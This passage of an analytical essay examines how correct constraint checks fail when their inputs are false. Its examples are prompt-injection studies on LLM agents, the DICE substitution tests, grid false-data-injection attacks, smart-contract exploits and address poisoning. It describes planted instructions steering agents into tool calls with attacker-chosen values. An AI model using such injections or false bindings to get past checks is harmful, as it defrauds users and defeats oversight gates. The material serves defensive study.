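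This is good evidence that a low score against unrelated goals can hide a weakness, but it doesn't prove that attacks work because their goals are nearby. The researchers generated the nearby goals and their instructions separately for each task but drew the unrelated ones from an existing stock, so better-fitting wording could explain part of the difference. The checks on agent tasks also differed. A nearby goal usually counted as reached if the agent called the right tool with the attacker's values, whereas an unrelated goal counted only if the attack changed the simulated environment. Gong and colleagues say their results don't show whether an attacker with a fixed goal, such as stealing a particular sum, would succeed more often by making it resemble the user's task.

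The planted texts were also still instructions to use a different value, and they didn't falsify the record of past payments. A gate that caps each payment at 1,000 would allow both 50 and 51, so it wouldn't protect the user from the error. But the cap would still work as intended, because the gate would read the 51 that the agent was about to send. To get a payment of 1,001 past that gate, an attacker would have to make the value that the gate reads differ from the actual payment.

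A gate could catch the change from 50 to 51 if ordinary code looked up the usual payment and required the new one to match. An attacker would then turn to the transaction records. If they could add a false Spotify payment of 51, the code might bind the wrong amount without reading any instruction.

### Well-formed inputs that misstate the request

Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *DICE*, come closest to an attack on bindings alone. They studied a system that decides, for instance, whether somebody may operate a machine. One component extracts facts from a document, and a second turns the company's policy into a question. A commercial service called Jev answers the question, a third component interprets the answer, and a fixed rule acts on the result. In their notation,

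$$s = E(x), \quad q = Q(s, \pi), \quad r \sim J(\cdot \mid s, q), \quad e = I(s, q, r), \quad y = F(e, \pi)$$

Here $x$ is the source document, $\pi$ the policy, $s$ the extracted facts, $q$ the question, $r$ Jev's answer, $e$ the interpretation of that answer and $y$ the decision. In the proposed design, language models perform $E$, $Q$ and $I$. Jev's role is roughly that of a solver in other systems, but Jev is a model and can make mistakes, so the researchers separately checked whether each answer was correct for the question it received.

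An input is well-typed if each value has the required form, such as a date in a date field, even if the value is wrong. If a credential expired on Monday but the extracted record gives Thursday, a format check accepts the record because both are valid dates. A question can also be well-formed but have the wrong meaning. If the fixed rule treats "yes" as approval, and the question is whether permission should be withheld, a correct "yes" lets the wrong person use the machine.

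Dong and colleagues tested three such changes, one at a time, on small sets of cases they had written themselves:

- **The facts.** They took six people whose credentials had expired and moved the extracted expiry date by up to five days, trying up to five changes for each person. Jev answered correctly for the altered record every time, and the system wrongly approved all six.
- **The question.** In 12 cases that should have led to refusal, they asked whether to withhold permission and left the rule that "yes" means approval in place. Jev answered 11 of these questions correctly, and all 11 answers led to wrongful approval. They didn't count the twelfth case as a success because Jev itself had made a mistake.
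- **The answer.** They took 12 people who had been eligible until their records changed, and reused Jev's genuine answer from before the change. The system wrongly approved all 12.

In another 36 cases, chosen so that such changes could reverse the decision, each of the three changes led to the wrong decision every time.

In all of these tests, ordinary code made the substitution, with no text planted by an attacker and no language model deceived. Dong and colleagues propose that prompt injection in a document could lead a language model to alter facts, leave out conditions or substitute a question, but they do not test this. The six wrong approvals out of six show that once a relevant fact is false, the later steps can all work correctly and still produce the wrong decision. They do not measure how often prompt injection would succeed.

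Reused answers add a timing problem to those already described for the treasury. Suppose the gate approves a $1 million purchase when the company holds $3.5 million of A's debt. If its holdings then rise to $4.5 million, the approval is still a genuine and correct answer to the earlier request, but using it for the new purchase would break the cap.

The researchers also tested checks meant to stop these attacks. Comparing the extracted facts with the original document stopped all six altered dates, but this version of the checks also rejected 3 of 36 legitimate records. The comparison depends on the assumption that nobody could change the original document. If an attacker had altered the expiry date there, the extracted record would have matched it. A check on whether the question matched the policy's meaning let through all 11 wrongful approvals, whereas a simpler check that "yes" meant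 approval let through none. Requiring each answer to belong to the current request stopped all 12 reused answers and rejected no legitimate ones.

### The experiment that is missing

A brief search found no published experiment that attacks the units or variable map of a language model that supplies inputs to an optimiser with fixed constraints. Such an experiment may exist, but the nearest results cover separate parts of the attack. Rizvani and colleagues show that changing a name can prevent a match, and Wang and Saxena show that a model may act on a false fact. Dong and colleagues show what can happen after a false value enters a system. Multiplying their success rates wouldn't give the chance of breaking the treasury's cap, because the experiments used different models and inputs, and none had such a cap.

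When Wang and Saxena tried five of their strongest attacks on GPT-4o, a larger model, false technical indicators and false agreement between sources failed every time, but specific false facts still worked in 93% of attempts. They think GPT-4o detected that the indicators and the supposed agreement contradicted its other data, while nothing in that data contradicted the false facts. Attacks on units and labels might differ in the same way. In the treasury, the bank balance contradicts a false unit but not a false label, so a model given the balance might detect only the false unit.

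But GPT-5, a reasoning model, didn't follow this pattern. False indicators succeeded against it 60% of the time and specific false facts 43%. Each of these tests used only five stocks, with three runs per attack, so the idea that models catch wrong units more easily than wrong labels is a reasonable but untested guess. Wang and Saxena also cite an experiment by Lee and Park in which changing the format of numbers, but not their values, altered pricing agents' decisions. If format alone can affect a model, showing it a second, correct figure may not be enough to make it notice a wrong unit.

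A direct test would keep the optimisation model, the cap and the solver fixed and let an attacker change one document that the language model reads. The researchers would keep a separate, accurate record of every holding. They would then count the runs in which the solver reports that the cap holds but real exposure is above it, and compare that count with the count from runs on unaltered documents.

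They would also have to set A's return above B's. Otherwise the optimiser has no reason to buy A's securities, and the attack appears to fail. A test with random returns would include many such cases and could make the system look safer than it is on days when A pays more.

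## Simulations of power grid dispatch with false inputs

Power engineers have run many experiments similar to this missing one, with inputs from electricity meters instead of a language model. They simulate an optimiser that enforces fixed physical limits on a grid while an attacker falsifies the meter readings it relies on. Because they also simulate the grid, they can compare the value the optimiser checked with the actual value in the simulation.

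### How a control centre decides where to generate

Economic dispatch means choosing how much each power station should produce so that total cost is as low as possible and no transmission line carries more than its rating. In a simplified form, the optimiser solves

$$\min_{p} \sum_g c_g\,p_g \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_g p_g = \sum_i L_i,\;\; -F_k \le f_k(p, L) \le F_k$$

Here $p_g$ is the output of station $g$, $c_g$ its cost per unit, $L_i$ the demand (or "load") at place $i$, $f_k$ the flow on line $k$ and $F_k$ that line's rating. Each station also has a minimum and maximum output. Physics determines how power divides among the lines, so the optimiser can change the flows only by changing how much each station produces.

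The ratings are the invariant, and the loads are bindings that come from meters. Meters are noisy and sometimes break, so the control centre first runs a program called a state estimator. In the simplified model that most of this research uses,

$$z = Hx + e$$

where $z$ is the list of readings, $x$ the unknown electrical state of the grid, and $e$ the meter errors. The matrix $H$ depends on which lines connect which places and on their electrical properties. There are more readings than unknowns, so the estimator finds the state $\hat{x}$ that fits them best and then calculates the residual, the distance between the actual readings and those that $\hat{x}$ predicts. If the residual exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the control centre looks for a bad reading and discards it.

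### False readings that fit the model

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that this check can't detect a certain kind of lie. Suppose the attacker picks any change $c$ to the state and adds $Hc$ to the readings. The best-fitting state then moves by exactly $c$, and

$$\|(z + Hc) - H(\hat{x} + c)\| = \|z - H\hat{x}\| \le \tau$$

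The readings and the predictions change by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same. The false readings describe a grid that could exist, so checking whether the readings agree with one another can't reveal that they don't describe the real grid.

The attacker has to know $H$ and be able to alter the right readings. Liu and colleagues measured how many meters an attacker would have to control on five standard test grids. Four meters were enough to introduce some error in every grid. In the largest grid, which has 1,122 meters, putting a chosen error into one chosen variable usually took about 10 meters, and ten variables took between 55 and 140. An attacker who could reach only a random set of meters would need 30% to 70% of all meters for a reasonable chance of success.

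Power companies usually keep the grid model secret, but this may not stop an attacker. Anwar and Mahmood (2026) describe a way to estimate, from the measurements alone, how demand at each place affects each line, even when the measurements are noisy and partly corrupted.

Liu and colleagues conclude in the 2011 journal version of their paper that real-world constraints strictly limit such attacks and that the attacks pose no immediate threat to power grids.

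### Moving demand on paper

Yuan, Li and Ren (2011), in *Modeling Load Redistribution Attacks in Power Systems*, studied the damage a false estimate can do when the dispatch program acts on it. In a load redistribution attack, false readings raise apparent demand in some places and lower it by the same amount in others, so total demand looks unchanged. To find the most damaging version, they nested one optimisation problem inside another. The attacker chooses the false loads, knowing that the control centre will respond with the cheapest dispatch for them.

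They tested this model on a grid with 14 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. They also separated immediate damage from delayed damage. *Quantitative Analysis of Load Redistribution Attacks in Power Systems* (Yuan, Li and Ren, 2012) adds a third level to the model for delayed damage, in which an overloaded line disconnects and the grid has to run without it.

A hypothetical grid with two towns shows how the overload happens. West and East each use 100 megawatts (MW), and the single line between them can carry 50 MW. Power costs \$20 per megawatt-hour in West and \$50 in East, so the optimiser schedules enough generation in West to meet West's demand and fill the line to East. The attacker then falsifies the demand data so that 10 MW of East's demand appears to be in West.

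| | Accurate readings | False readings |
|---|---|---|
| Reported demand, West and East | 100 and 100 | 110 and 90 |
| Real demand, West and East | 100 and 100 | 100 and 100 |
| Output chosen, West and East | 150 and 50 | 160 and 40 |
| Reported flow on the line | 50 | 50 |
| Real flow on the line | 50 | 60 |
| Cost per hour | \$5,500 | \$5,200 |

The false input puts West's demand at 110 MW, so the optimiser schedules 160 MW of generation there and calculates that 50 MW will leave on the line. West uses only 100 MW, so the line actually carries 60 MW. In general, if the attacker overstates West's demand by $d$ MW, a dispatch that meets the 50 MW limit according to the false data can have a real flow of up to $50 + d$ MW. Total output still equals total demand.

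To hide the change, the attacker also has to falsify the flow readings at both ends of the line, which makes four readings including the two for demand. The minimum in the test grids is also four meters, because a place with only one line appears in four readings.

As in the treasury, the attack works only if the limit affects the outcome. If the line could carry 120 MW, the optimiser would assign all generation to West. The real flow would be 100 MW and the reported flow 90 MW, both within the rating.

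### The overloads in published simulations

Kaviani and Hedman (2019), in *A Detection Mechanism against Load-Redistribution Attacks in Smart Grids*, work through an example with three buses and a line rated at 30 MW. Two of the buses have real loads of 100 MW each. When the attacker falsely shifted 5 MW (5%) of load between them, the real flow on the line was 34 MW, and with a 10 MW shift it was 38 MW. The reported flow was 30 MW in both cases. Each megawatt of false demand added 0.8 MW to the overload, because a fifth of the extra power took the longer route through the third bus. The dispatch cost fell from \$11,725 to \$11,575 as the overload grew, so an operator watching costs would have seen an improvement.

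They then used a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 buses, allowing the attacker to change each load by up to 10%. The control room's figure for the targeted line was 926.62 MW, exactly its rating, while the real flow was about 1,178 MW, 27% above the rating. They calculated that changes of 4.25% would have been enough to start overloading this line.

These figures show what can happen on a crowded grid, but they are little evidence of how often real grids are that crowded. Kaviani and Hedman lowered the line ratings in the Polish model to create cases that an attack could exploit. In *Vulnerability Analysis and Consequences of False Data Injection Attack*, Liang, Sankar and Kosut (2015) tried 38 attack scenarios on a 24-bus grid and gave the attacker control of every meter. At the normal ratings, no attack overloaded its target, and when the attacker could shift each load by at most 20%,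 none changed the flow on its target by more than 1%. Overloads appeared only after they halved all the ratings.

To check whether the result depended on the simplified model of the grid, Liang and colleagues also planned an attack with that model and ran it on a full nonlinear one. The attack overloaded its target and three other lines, although they had to relax some ratings by hand for the comparison.

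Real dispatch software also plans for equipment failures. *A Verifiable Framework for Cyber-Physical Attacks and Countermeasures* (2021) describes an attack on such software in which the attacker tries to maximize the flow on a chosen line after another component has failed.

An attacker who wants money may instead understate a line's capacity. The *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) describes such an attack. The optimiser runs more expensive power stations to avoid congestion that doesn't exist. This raises electricity prices without overloading anything.

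### What the defences cost

The most direct defence is to protect some meters so that nobody can alter them. Write $H_s$ for the rows of $H$ that belong to protected meters. False readings that leave those meters alone and still fit the model perfectly must satisfy

$$H_s\,c = 0$$

If the protected readings are enough to determine the whole state of the grid, the only solution is $c = 0$, which means no attack. Determining the whole state takes at least as many protected meters as unknowns, or about 300 of the 1,122 meters in the largest grid that Liu and colleagues tested. Much of the research is therefore about how to protect the most important variables by securing the cheapest set of meters.

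Even then the protection isn't perfect. Kaviani and Hedman cite earlier work in which a single unprotected meter was enough for an attack. This may be partly because the residual check has to tolerate ordinary noise. Liu and colleagues proved in 2011 that an attacker who can't match the model exactly can still use this tolerance to introduce a limited error.

Another defence adds independent sensors, often phasor measurement units, which measure voltage angles directly. *Joint Sensor Deployment and Physics-Informed Graph Transformer for Smart Grid Attack Detection* (2026) combines sensor placement with a trained detector. But *ROAM* (2026) warns that attackers can also spoof phasor units and compromise the computers that collect their data. It proposes to keep changing the grid's configuration, including which sensor has which identifier, so that an attacker's knowledge goes out of date.

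Engineers can also leave the meters as they are and make the limit stricter. Instead of checking each line against the reported loads, the optimiser checks it against every set of loads $u$ in a range $U$ that should contain the real ones:

$$-F_k \le f_k(p, u) \le F_k \quad \text{for every } u \in U$$

This is a robust constraint. It resembles the strict reading of a formula with missing facts, but here the missing fact is how far the reported loads are from the true loads. In the simplified model, it amounts to lowering each line's rating by the largest error that the range allows. The attacker needs to find the same error, and Kaviani and Hedman prove that ranking the buses by their influence on the line is enough to find it.

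In the two-town grid, allowing for an error of 10 MW means planning for a flow of at most 40 MW. Under attack, the optimiser then schedules 150 MW in West, and the real flow is 50 MW, exactly the rating. With accurate readings, it schedules 140 MW in West and 60 MW in East, which costs \$5,800 an hour instead of \$5,500. The company pays the extra \$300 an hour whether or not anyone attacks. On the Polish line, a margin large enough for Kaviani and Hedman's worst attack would take up about 27% of the rated capacity.

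*Safety-Aware Zero Trust Enforcement for IoT and Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) calculates the margin for a 30-bus grid from the errors in its flow predictions when there is no attack. That margin is reasonable for ordinary errors, but an attacker can choose a larger error than any in the sample. A robust constraint therefore works best with an alarm for loads far from the forecast, so that the margin only has to cover shifts too small to trigger the alarm.

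Another way to reduce the cost is to tighten the limits only when there are signs of an attack. Kaviani and Hedman's detector looks for the predictable pattern that the most damaging false loads follow. For each important line, it raises an alarm if demand at more than half of the influential buses has moved noticeably in the direction that would overload the line. They say that it separates attacks perfectly from random noise, but the attacks in these tests were random variations on the pattern that the detector looks for. A better test would use an attacker who knows the rule, though they argue that such an attacker would have to give up most of the overload to stay hidden.

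*An Enhanced Energy Management System Including a Real-Time Load-Redistribution Threat Analysis Tool* (Kaviani and Hedman, 2020) connects a detector of this kind to the dispatch program. When the detector flags an attack, the program estimates the real loads and adds line limits based on those estimates. This avoids the cost of a permanent margin, but it does not protect against an attack that the detector misses.

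### From meters to documents

The simulations are good evidence that a correct optimiser with fixed limits can cause a real breach when its inputs are false. The soundness condition fails in the same way in the treasury. Load redistribution most resembles the false issuer label, since both leave the recorded total unchanged.

The defences are harder to transfer. In the two-town grid, one meter on the line that the attacker couldn't alter would read 60 MW when the control room expected 50, because it measures the actual flow. A bond carries no physical trace of who borrowed the money. The treasury can compare the label with other documents, but those could also be false, and the loss appears only if A fails to repay.

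Robust constraints are similarly difficult to apply to issuer labels. Demand in a town rarely strays far from its forecast, so engineers can set a range around the reported figure. A false label can hide a position of any size, so a robust cap on A would have to include every bond whose issuer is in doubt, as with unrecognised names. Bond amounts are more like demand, because the treasury can compare them with past holdings and its bank balance.

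The two kinds of attack also require different amounts of access. An attacker on a grid has to change several readings at once, often from different sites, and make them consistent. A language model may take the amount, the unit and the issuer from the same document, so whoever wrote it can make them agree without extra effort. The four-meter figure therefore doesn't indicate how hard it would be to deceive a treasury agent.

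A grid attacker who knows $H$ can calculate in advance exactly which false readings will pass. There is no such matrix for a language model, so an attacker has to experiment with different wordings. Without a matrix, defenders also can't calculate the worst error that their checks would let through or how large a margin would cover it.

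## Incidents in which the rule held and the mapping was wrong

The grid cases were simulations. Some of the best records of real losses come from smart contracts, programs that hold and move money on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain. Outsiders can usually read a contract's rules and see how much money moved. In the cases below, ordinary code or a person supplied the values, not a language model.

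| Case | Kind | Rule | Wrong mapping | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrueUSD on Compound, 2021–22 | Flaw found before use | Nobody may sweep out a market's own token | One token had two addresses | None, with about \$88 million in the market |
| THORChain, 2021 | Attack | Pay out only for assets received | A worthless token counted as ether | About \$139,000 |
| Cashio, 2022 | Attack | Issue coins only against approved collateral | Worthless tokens counted as approved collateral | About \$52 million |
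| Moonwell, 2026 | Accident | Let others take collateral that is worth too little | A price in ether counted as a price in dollars | \$1.78 million in bad debt, and losses to borrowers |
| Mars Climate Orbiter, 1999 | Accident | Keep to the planned path | Pound-seconds counted as newton-seconds | A \$125 million spacecraft |
| Address poisoning | Attacks on people | Move money only with the owner's signature | A look-alike address passed for a familiar one | At least \$83.8 million |

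### One token with two addresses

Compound is a lending service that runs on smart contracts. Users deposit a token in a market, other users borrow it, and the depositors hold receipts they can later exchange for the token plus interest. One of these markets held TrueUSD, a token that its issuer backs with dollars in bank accounts.

People sometimes send tokens to a contract by mistake. Each Compound market therefore had a function that sent stray tokens to an account under the control of Compound's voters. Anyone could call it and say which token to send, so it needed a rule to protect the market's own deposits:

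$$\text{address of the token to send} \neq \text{address of the market's own token}$$

TrueUSD's issuer had replaced its original contract with a newer one but left the old one running, and the old contract forwarded every instruction to the new one. The same balance therefore had two addresses, though unlike in structuring, the money stayed in one place. Compound's rule blocked only the newer address. A caller who gave the older one would pass the check, and the function would send away all the TrueUSD in the market.

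The auditors who found the flaw explain in ChainSecurity's *TrueUSD ↔ Compound Vulnerability* (2022) how somebody could have profited from it, even though the tokens would have gone to Compound. Each receipt is worth

$$\frac{\text{cash} + \text{loans} - \text{reserves}}{\text{number of receipts}}$$

so removing the cash makes receipts cheap until somebody returns it. Suppose the market has 44 million in cash, 44 million out on loan, no reserves and 88 million receipts. A receipt is worth 1 before the cash leaves and 0.5 afterwards. A newcomer who then deposits 44 million gets 88 million receipts. Once the missing cash comes back, each receipt is worth 0.75, so the newcomer has gained 22 million and the earlier depositors have lost the same amount. ChainSecurity estimated a profit of about \$3.1 million from a different method, in which a borrower repays less than they borrowed, at a time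 when the market was smaller.

Auditors had approved both contracts separately, and the flaw arose only when the two interacted. According to OpenZeppelin, a security firm that Compound had hired, the flaw existed from 21 May 2021, when the market opened, until 23 February 2022.

Any change to Compound's contracts had to stay in public view for seven days, so a repair there might have given an attacker time to work out what was wrong. As many as 30 other services also listed TrueUSD. OpenZeppelin therefore took the details to TrustToken, TrueUSD's developer, which within a day blocked the old contract from reaching the new one. This removed the alias for every service at once, and nobody lost any money.

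ChainSecurity also describes a repair that doesn't depend on the issuer. The function can measure the market's balance before and after it sends the stray tokens, and cancel the transfer if the balance has changed. This costs a little more in fees, but it works however many addresses a token has, because it measures what the rule is meant to protect. In the two-town grid, an accurate meter on the line would do the same job. In April 2023, ChainSecurity described another flaw involving tokens with two addresses, in which loans from Balancer, a trading service, could be used to make a project's funds inaccessible.

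### A token with the symbol ETH

THORChain is a network for swapping assets between blockchains. Its Bifröst program monitors the Ethereum blockchain and reports which assets have arrived. The network then pays out other assets of equal value. Ether is Ethereum's own currency, but anyone can create another token on Ethereum and give it any symbol, including one already in use.

THORChain's post-mortem traces the 2021 loss to a default value. The program first labelled each deposit as ether. If the deposit was another token, the program was supposed to replace this label with the token's symbol and address, but it skipped that step when the symbol was "ETH". The attacker's token had that symbol, so the deposit kept the label for real ether.

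The attacker made five deposits that contained no ether. The network treated them as about 62 ether and paid for them in three other tokens. It also refunded a sixth transaction in real ether. The node operators, who run the network's computers, stopped the network 20 minutes after users reported something odd, and trading resumed after six hours.

The repair made the starting label empty, so a deposit the program can't identify no longer counts as anything. The medical-records rules of Mondl and colleagues had a similarly permissive default. THORChain's default was worse because an attacker could choose the input that triggered it and be paid for the result.

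Two larger attacks on THORChain in July 2021, which used false amounts instead of a false label, cost about \$8 million each. THORChain's *Post-mortem* explains that in one of them the program read the amount attached to a transaction, even though the attacker's contract had kept the money. At one point the network's records showed 13,000 ether when it held only 700. Engineers then changed the program to read deposit amounts only from a record that a contract issues when money arrives, but the next attacker faked such a record.

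### Accounts that vouched for one another

Cashio issued CASH, a coin meant to stay worth one dollar, on the Solana blockchain. Its rule was that nobody could obtain new CASH without depositing approved collateral. The person asking for new coins supplied the records the program needed to apply this rule, including the "bank" account that tracked which collateral was acceptable.

The program compared these accounts with one another. According to BlockSec's *Revisiting the CashioApp Security Incident* (2022), its only test of the bank account was whether the collateral account referred to it. On 23 March 2022, an attacker created both accounts and the others the program required, and made them all agree. The program then issued 2 billion CASH against worthless tokens. The attacker exchanged coins for about \$52 million of other people's money, and the price of CASH fell to zero. BlockSec puts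 the number of new coins at 20 billion, but CertiK's *Cashio App Incident Analysis*, which follows the individual transactions, and the security firm Ackee both give 2 billion.

The International Business Times quoted the researcher samczsun's explanation that "there's no trusted root". If a program only checks that $a = b$, $b = c$ and $c = d$, anyone who can choose all four values can pass. More checks of this type would not have helped. The false meter readings that Liu and colleagues described passed for the same reason, as do Douceur's invented names when they are used to vouch for each other.

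BlockSec's repair adds one line, which requires the bank account to belong to the real CASH currency. The attacker could not substitute a fake currency here, because the aim was to obtain real CASH. Only one bank account can pass the new check, because Solana derives the bank account's address from the currency's address, through one intermediate account.

In Ackee's slightly different explanation, the program did not check whether the collateral was a genuine token from Saber, the exchange whose tokens Cashio accepted. Ackee's listing of the program already contains BlockSec's extra line, possibly because Ackee copied the program after its repair. Under both explanations, the program accepted a complete set of accounts that the attacker had made up.

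Ackee adds that no outside auditor had reviewed Cashio. According to CertiK, the attacker had still not returned about \$25 million by June 2022. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2022) interviewed a law student who had put \$50,000 into a pool containing CASH nine days before the attack and later found it worth nothing.

### A ratio that became a dollar price

Moonwell is another lending service. If a borrower's collateral becomes worth too little compared with the loan, anyone may repay part of the loan and take collateral in exchange, which is called liquidation. Moonwell's contracts get their prices from an oracle, a program that supplies outside facts to a blockchain.

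Some borrowers had put up cbETH, a token from the exchange Coinbase that stands for ether earning rewards. The oracle should have calculated its price in two steps:

$$\frac{\text{dollars}}{\text{cbETH}} = \frac{\text{ether}}{\text{cbETH}} \times \frac{\text{dollars}}{\text{ether}}$$

In February 2026, a new configuration left out the second factor. According to Moonwell's post-mortem, quoted in Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, the oracle reported the value of one cbETH in ether, about 1.12, as its price in dollars, when the market price was roughly \$2,200. The reported price was too low by a factor of nearly 2,000.

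The liquidation rule then worked as written. If a borrower owed \$1,000 against one cbETH priced at \$1.12, a liquidator could repay about a dollar and take the whole token, leaving \$999 of debt with no collateral. Liquidators took 1,096 cbETH this way, leaving Moonwell with \$1.78 million of bad debt.

The Cryptonomist's *Moonwell sets out $2.68M cbETH liquidation compensation framework* (2026) reports that Moonwell later counted about 181 borrowers with net losses of \$2.68 million. Adding this to the bad debt would probably overstate the harm, because the same money can appear in both totals. A borrower who lost the collateral but never repaid the loan has passed part of the loss on to Moonwell.

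Pricing collateral too low makes a lender more cautious about new loans, but it also triggers liquidations, so an error that is safe under one rule causes harm under another. In the treasury, overstating exposure costs only some interest because no rule forces the treasury to sell.

The wrong price was an accident, since nobody had tampered with the oracle. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* describes people and automated traders rushing to profit from the error.

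Moonwell's monitoring detected the problem, and the team sharply cut the limits on new loans and deposits. But correcting the oracle required a vote and a waiting period that together took five days, and liquidations continued in the meantime. Such delays make it harder for someone to add a bad rule to a contract, but this one also kept a bad binding in place.

An AI system appears to have helped write the code. Protos reports that a Moonwell developer submitted the change with Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, listed as co-author. The OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026) is weak confirmation, because a model wrote the summary and the OECD says it should not be taken as its official view. Web3 Is Going Just Great says that an AI tool produced at least part of the code. It adds that the auditor who first blamed Claude later accepted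 that senior developers could have made the same mistake, but still criticised the lack of thorough testing. Mikko Ohtamaa of Trading Strategy similarly said that no test checked whether the price was sensible.

These reports don't establish who wrote the faulty part, or whether a person working alone would have avoided the mistake. Claude's reported role also differs from that of the models in VeriGuard or the airline checker, because Claude helped write a fixed piece of the interpretation map in advance and ordinary code then supplied the price.

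Harrison (2026), in *Moonwell's latest $9M attack marks four incidents in a year*, reports that an attacker drained almost \$9 million from Moonwell in August 2026 after manipulating the price of MAMO, a token that Moonwell accepted as collateral. Better handling of units could not have prevented this further loss, because an oracle can report a market price accurately even when somebody has just pushed that price up.

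### The same error on the way to Mars

In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter, which the Los Angeles Times valued at \$125 million in *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error*. Lockheed Martin, which built the spacecraft, supplied data in pound-seconds, a unit of impulse (force multiplied by time). Navigators at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) read the figures as newton-seconds. One pound-second is about 4.45 newton-seconds, so an impulse of 445 newton-seconds appeared in their calculations as 100.

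The navigators had no gate, so this case resembles the others only in the binding, where correct equations received a number that didn't mean what they assumed. Unlike at Three Mile Island, someone had written down what the value was supposed to mean. NASA (2009) says the software requirements specified metric units, but the checks before launch failed to confirm that the software met them.

According to NASA, several anomalies during the flight suggested a problem with the software, but the team did not follow them up properly because it did not fully understand the spacecraft's design and its groups communicated badly. In a JPL statement, the lab's director regretted "our inability to recognize and correct this simple error". Some software is designed to catch such mistakes earlier by tracking units automatically.

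A price of \$1.12 for cbETH is obviously wrong, but an error of a factor of 4.45 can pass for an ordinary discrepancy. Moonwell's monitoring detected the larger error, but the Mars Climate Orbiter's navigators did not identify theirs in time to save the spacecraft. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) gave the root causes of the loss and made recommendations for Mars Polar Lander, which was already in flight.

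### Copying the wrong address

People also make mapping errors, and criminals have found a way to cause them in large numbers. A blockchain moves money only if the money's owner signs the transaction. The owner also has to identify the recipient by an address, which is 40 characters long on Ethereum. Wallet software often shortens these addresses on screen, and *There Will Be Spam* (2026) explains that users then rely on the first and last few characters.

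In address poisoning, an attacker creates an address with the same beginning and end as one the victim has paid before. The attacker then makes a tiny or empty transfer involving that address appear in the victim's transaction history. If the victim later copies the attacker's address from the history to make a payment, the signature is valid and the network carries out the payment as instructed.

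*Blockchain Address Poisoning* (Tsuchiya, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports 270 million address poisoning attempts against 17 million targets over two years on Ethereum and BSC, another large blockchain. Of these, 6,633 led to payments to the attacker, or about one for every 41,000 attempts and one for every 2,600 people targeted. Losses totaled at least \$83.8 million. They averaged about \$12,600 per successful attack and 31 cents per attempt, so the scheme can be profitable as long as an attempt costs less than 31 cents.

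The security company Blockaid reports a far higher success rate. It flagged 65.4 million poisoning transactions from January 2025 onwards and says about 316,000 of them, or roughly one in 200, led victims to send money. The periods differ, and a cut in Ethereum's fees in December 2025 made attempts cheaper, but lower fees would not obviously make each attempt 200 times more likely to work. Tsuchiya and colleagues therefore probably define an attempt or a success differently from Blockaid. Their figure was peer reviewed, while Blockaid sells protection against such attacks.

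Losses from misused addresses in general may be much larger. *Lost in Blockchain Address Misuse* links 65,340 risky addresses to losses of more than \$574.8 million. Its detection methods had a precision of 99.11%, so nearly all the cases they flagged were real, but precision doesn't measure how many cases they missed.

The fix is to compare more of the address. Each character of an Ethereum address has 16 possible values, so matching eight chosen characters takes about $16^8$, or 4.3 billion, tries on average. Each further character multiplies the work by 16, which makes matching all 40 infeasible. Tsuchiya and colleagues identified one large group of attackers that appears to use graphics processors for this search, so eight characters are too few to rely on.

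A program that compares complete addresses would not confuse a look-alike address with the original. It could still pay the wrong person if its rule were to reuse the address from the latest transaction, because an attacker can add an entry to the transaction history.

### Why incidents can't give a failure rate

Incident reports can't establish an error rate for mappings, because they cover only some of the wrong mappings and don't give the total number of mappings. Contracts read prices and addresses correctly every day, and nobody writes post-mortems about those cases. Compound had 18 markets in February 2022, and auditors found a dangerous alias in one of them. That case is on the list because it went wrong, so one in 18 is not an estimate of how often contracts misidentify tokens by their addresses.

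Address poisoning is the only one of these cases with a count of attempts. The figures compare successful attacks with failed ones, but don't include the share of all payments that reach the right person.

The top number is also incomplete. TrueUSD's second address caused no visible trouble for nine months. If ChainSecurity had missed it and TrustToken had later retired the old contract for another reason, nobody would have recorded a flaw. Errors that only block legitimate actions also attract little attention, because no money disappears.

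The size of a loss is a poor guide to which kind of error is most common or most serious. Cashio lost nearly 400 times as much as THORChain lost to the false ETH token. The gap is due more to how much money each attacker could reach, and how quickly somebody stopped them, than to any difference in danger between a missing anchor and a false label.

It is also unclear whether a company's treasury would do better or worse than these services. Strangers can study most smart contracts and call them directly, and victims can seldom reverse a payment, so attackers have good reason to look for flaws. A treasury is less exposed in both respects, but fewer outsiders would examine its registry, so a wrong entry might go uncorrected longer.

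A fair estimate would need a sample chosen before anyone knew which mappings were wrong. Researchers could, for example, take every token that the main lending services accepted on a given date and check each one for additional addresses and a price in the wrong unit.

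## What unit checking can and cannot catch

Software can detect some unit errors automatically. Moonwell's oracle supplied a price in ether per token where the lending rule needed dollars per token, and a unit checker could have rejected that formula before anyone used it. Such a checker makes the unit part of a number's type, which determines what operations the programming language allows on it. F# has this feature, but Solidity, a language for smart contracts, does not, so Trail of Bits' *Spotting issues in DeFi with dimensional analysis* (2026) advises programmers to write the units in comments.

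### How a program keeps track of units

Kennedy (1997), in *Relational Parametricity and Units of Measure*, sets out the rules:

- A program may add, subtract or compare two numbers only if they have the same unit.
- Multiplying two numbers multiplies their units, and dividing them divides their units. A price of 98 dollars per bond times 10 bonds gives 980 dollars.
- A constant such as 2 has no unit. Zero is an exception and fits every unit.

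Suppose the treasury's cap is in dollars, but the holdings report gives exposure to A in cents. The gate would have to check

$$450{,}000{,}000\ \text{cents} \le 5{,}000{,}000\ \text{dollars}$$

The type rules reject this comparison because the units differ. Kennedy notes that a compiler, which translates source code for the machine, could insert the conversion automatically. The cents then cancel:

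$$450{,}000{,}000\ \text{cents} \times 0.01\ \frac{\text{dollars}}{\text{cent}} = 4{,}500{,}000\ \text{dollars} \le 5{,}000{,}000\ \text{dollars}$$

Comparing the bare numbers would have blocked a holding that is within the limit. The opposite mistake, allowing a holding that exceeds the limit, is more dangerous. If the cap is stored as 500,000,000 cents and exposure as 20,000,000 dollars, a comparison of the bare numbers passes even though the exposure is four times the cap.

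Some tools are too permissive to serve as a gate. *impunity*, a Python library, can change the source code to make units agree, but it checks only the places where a programmer has supplied a unit, and its warnings don't stop the program. A gate should block when a unit is missing.

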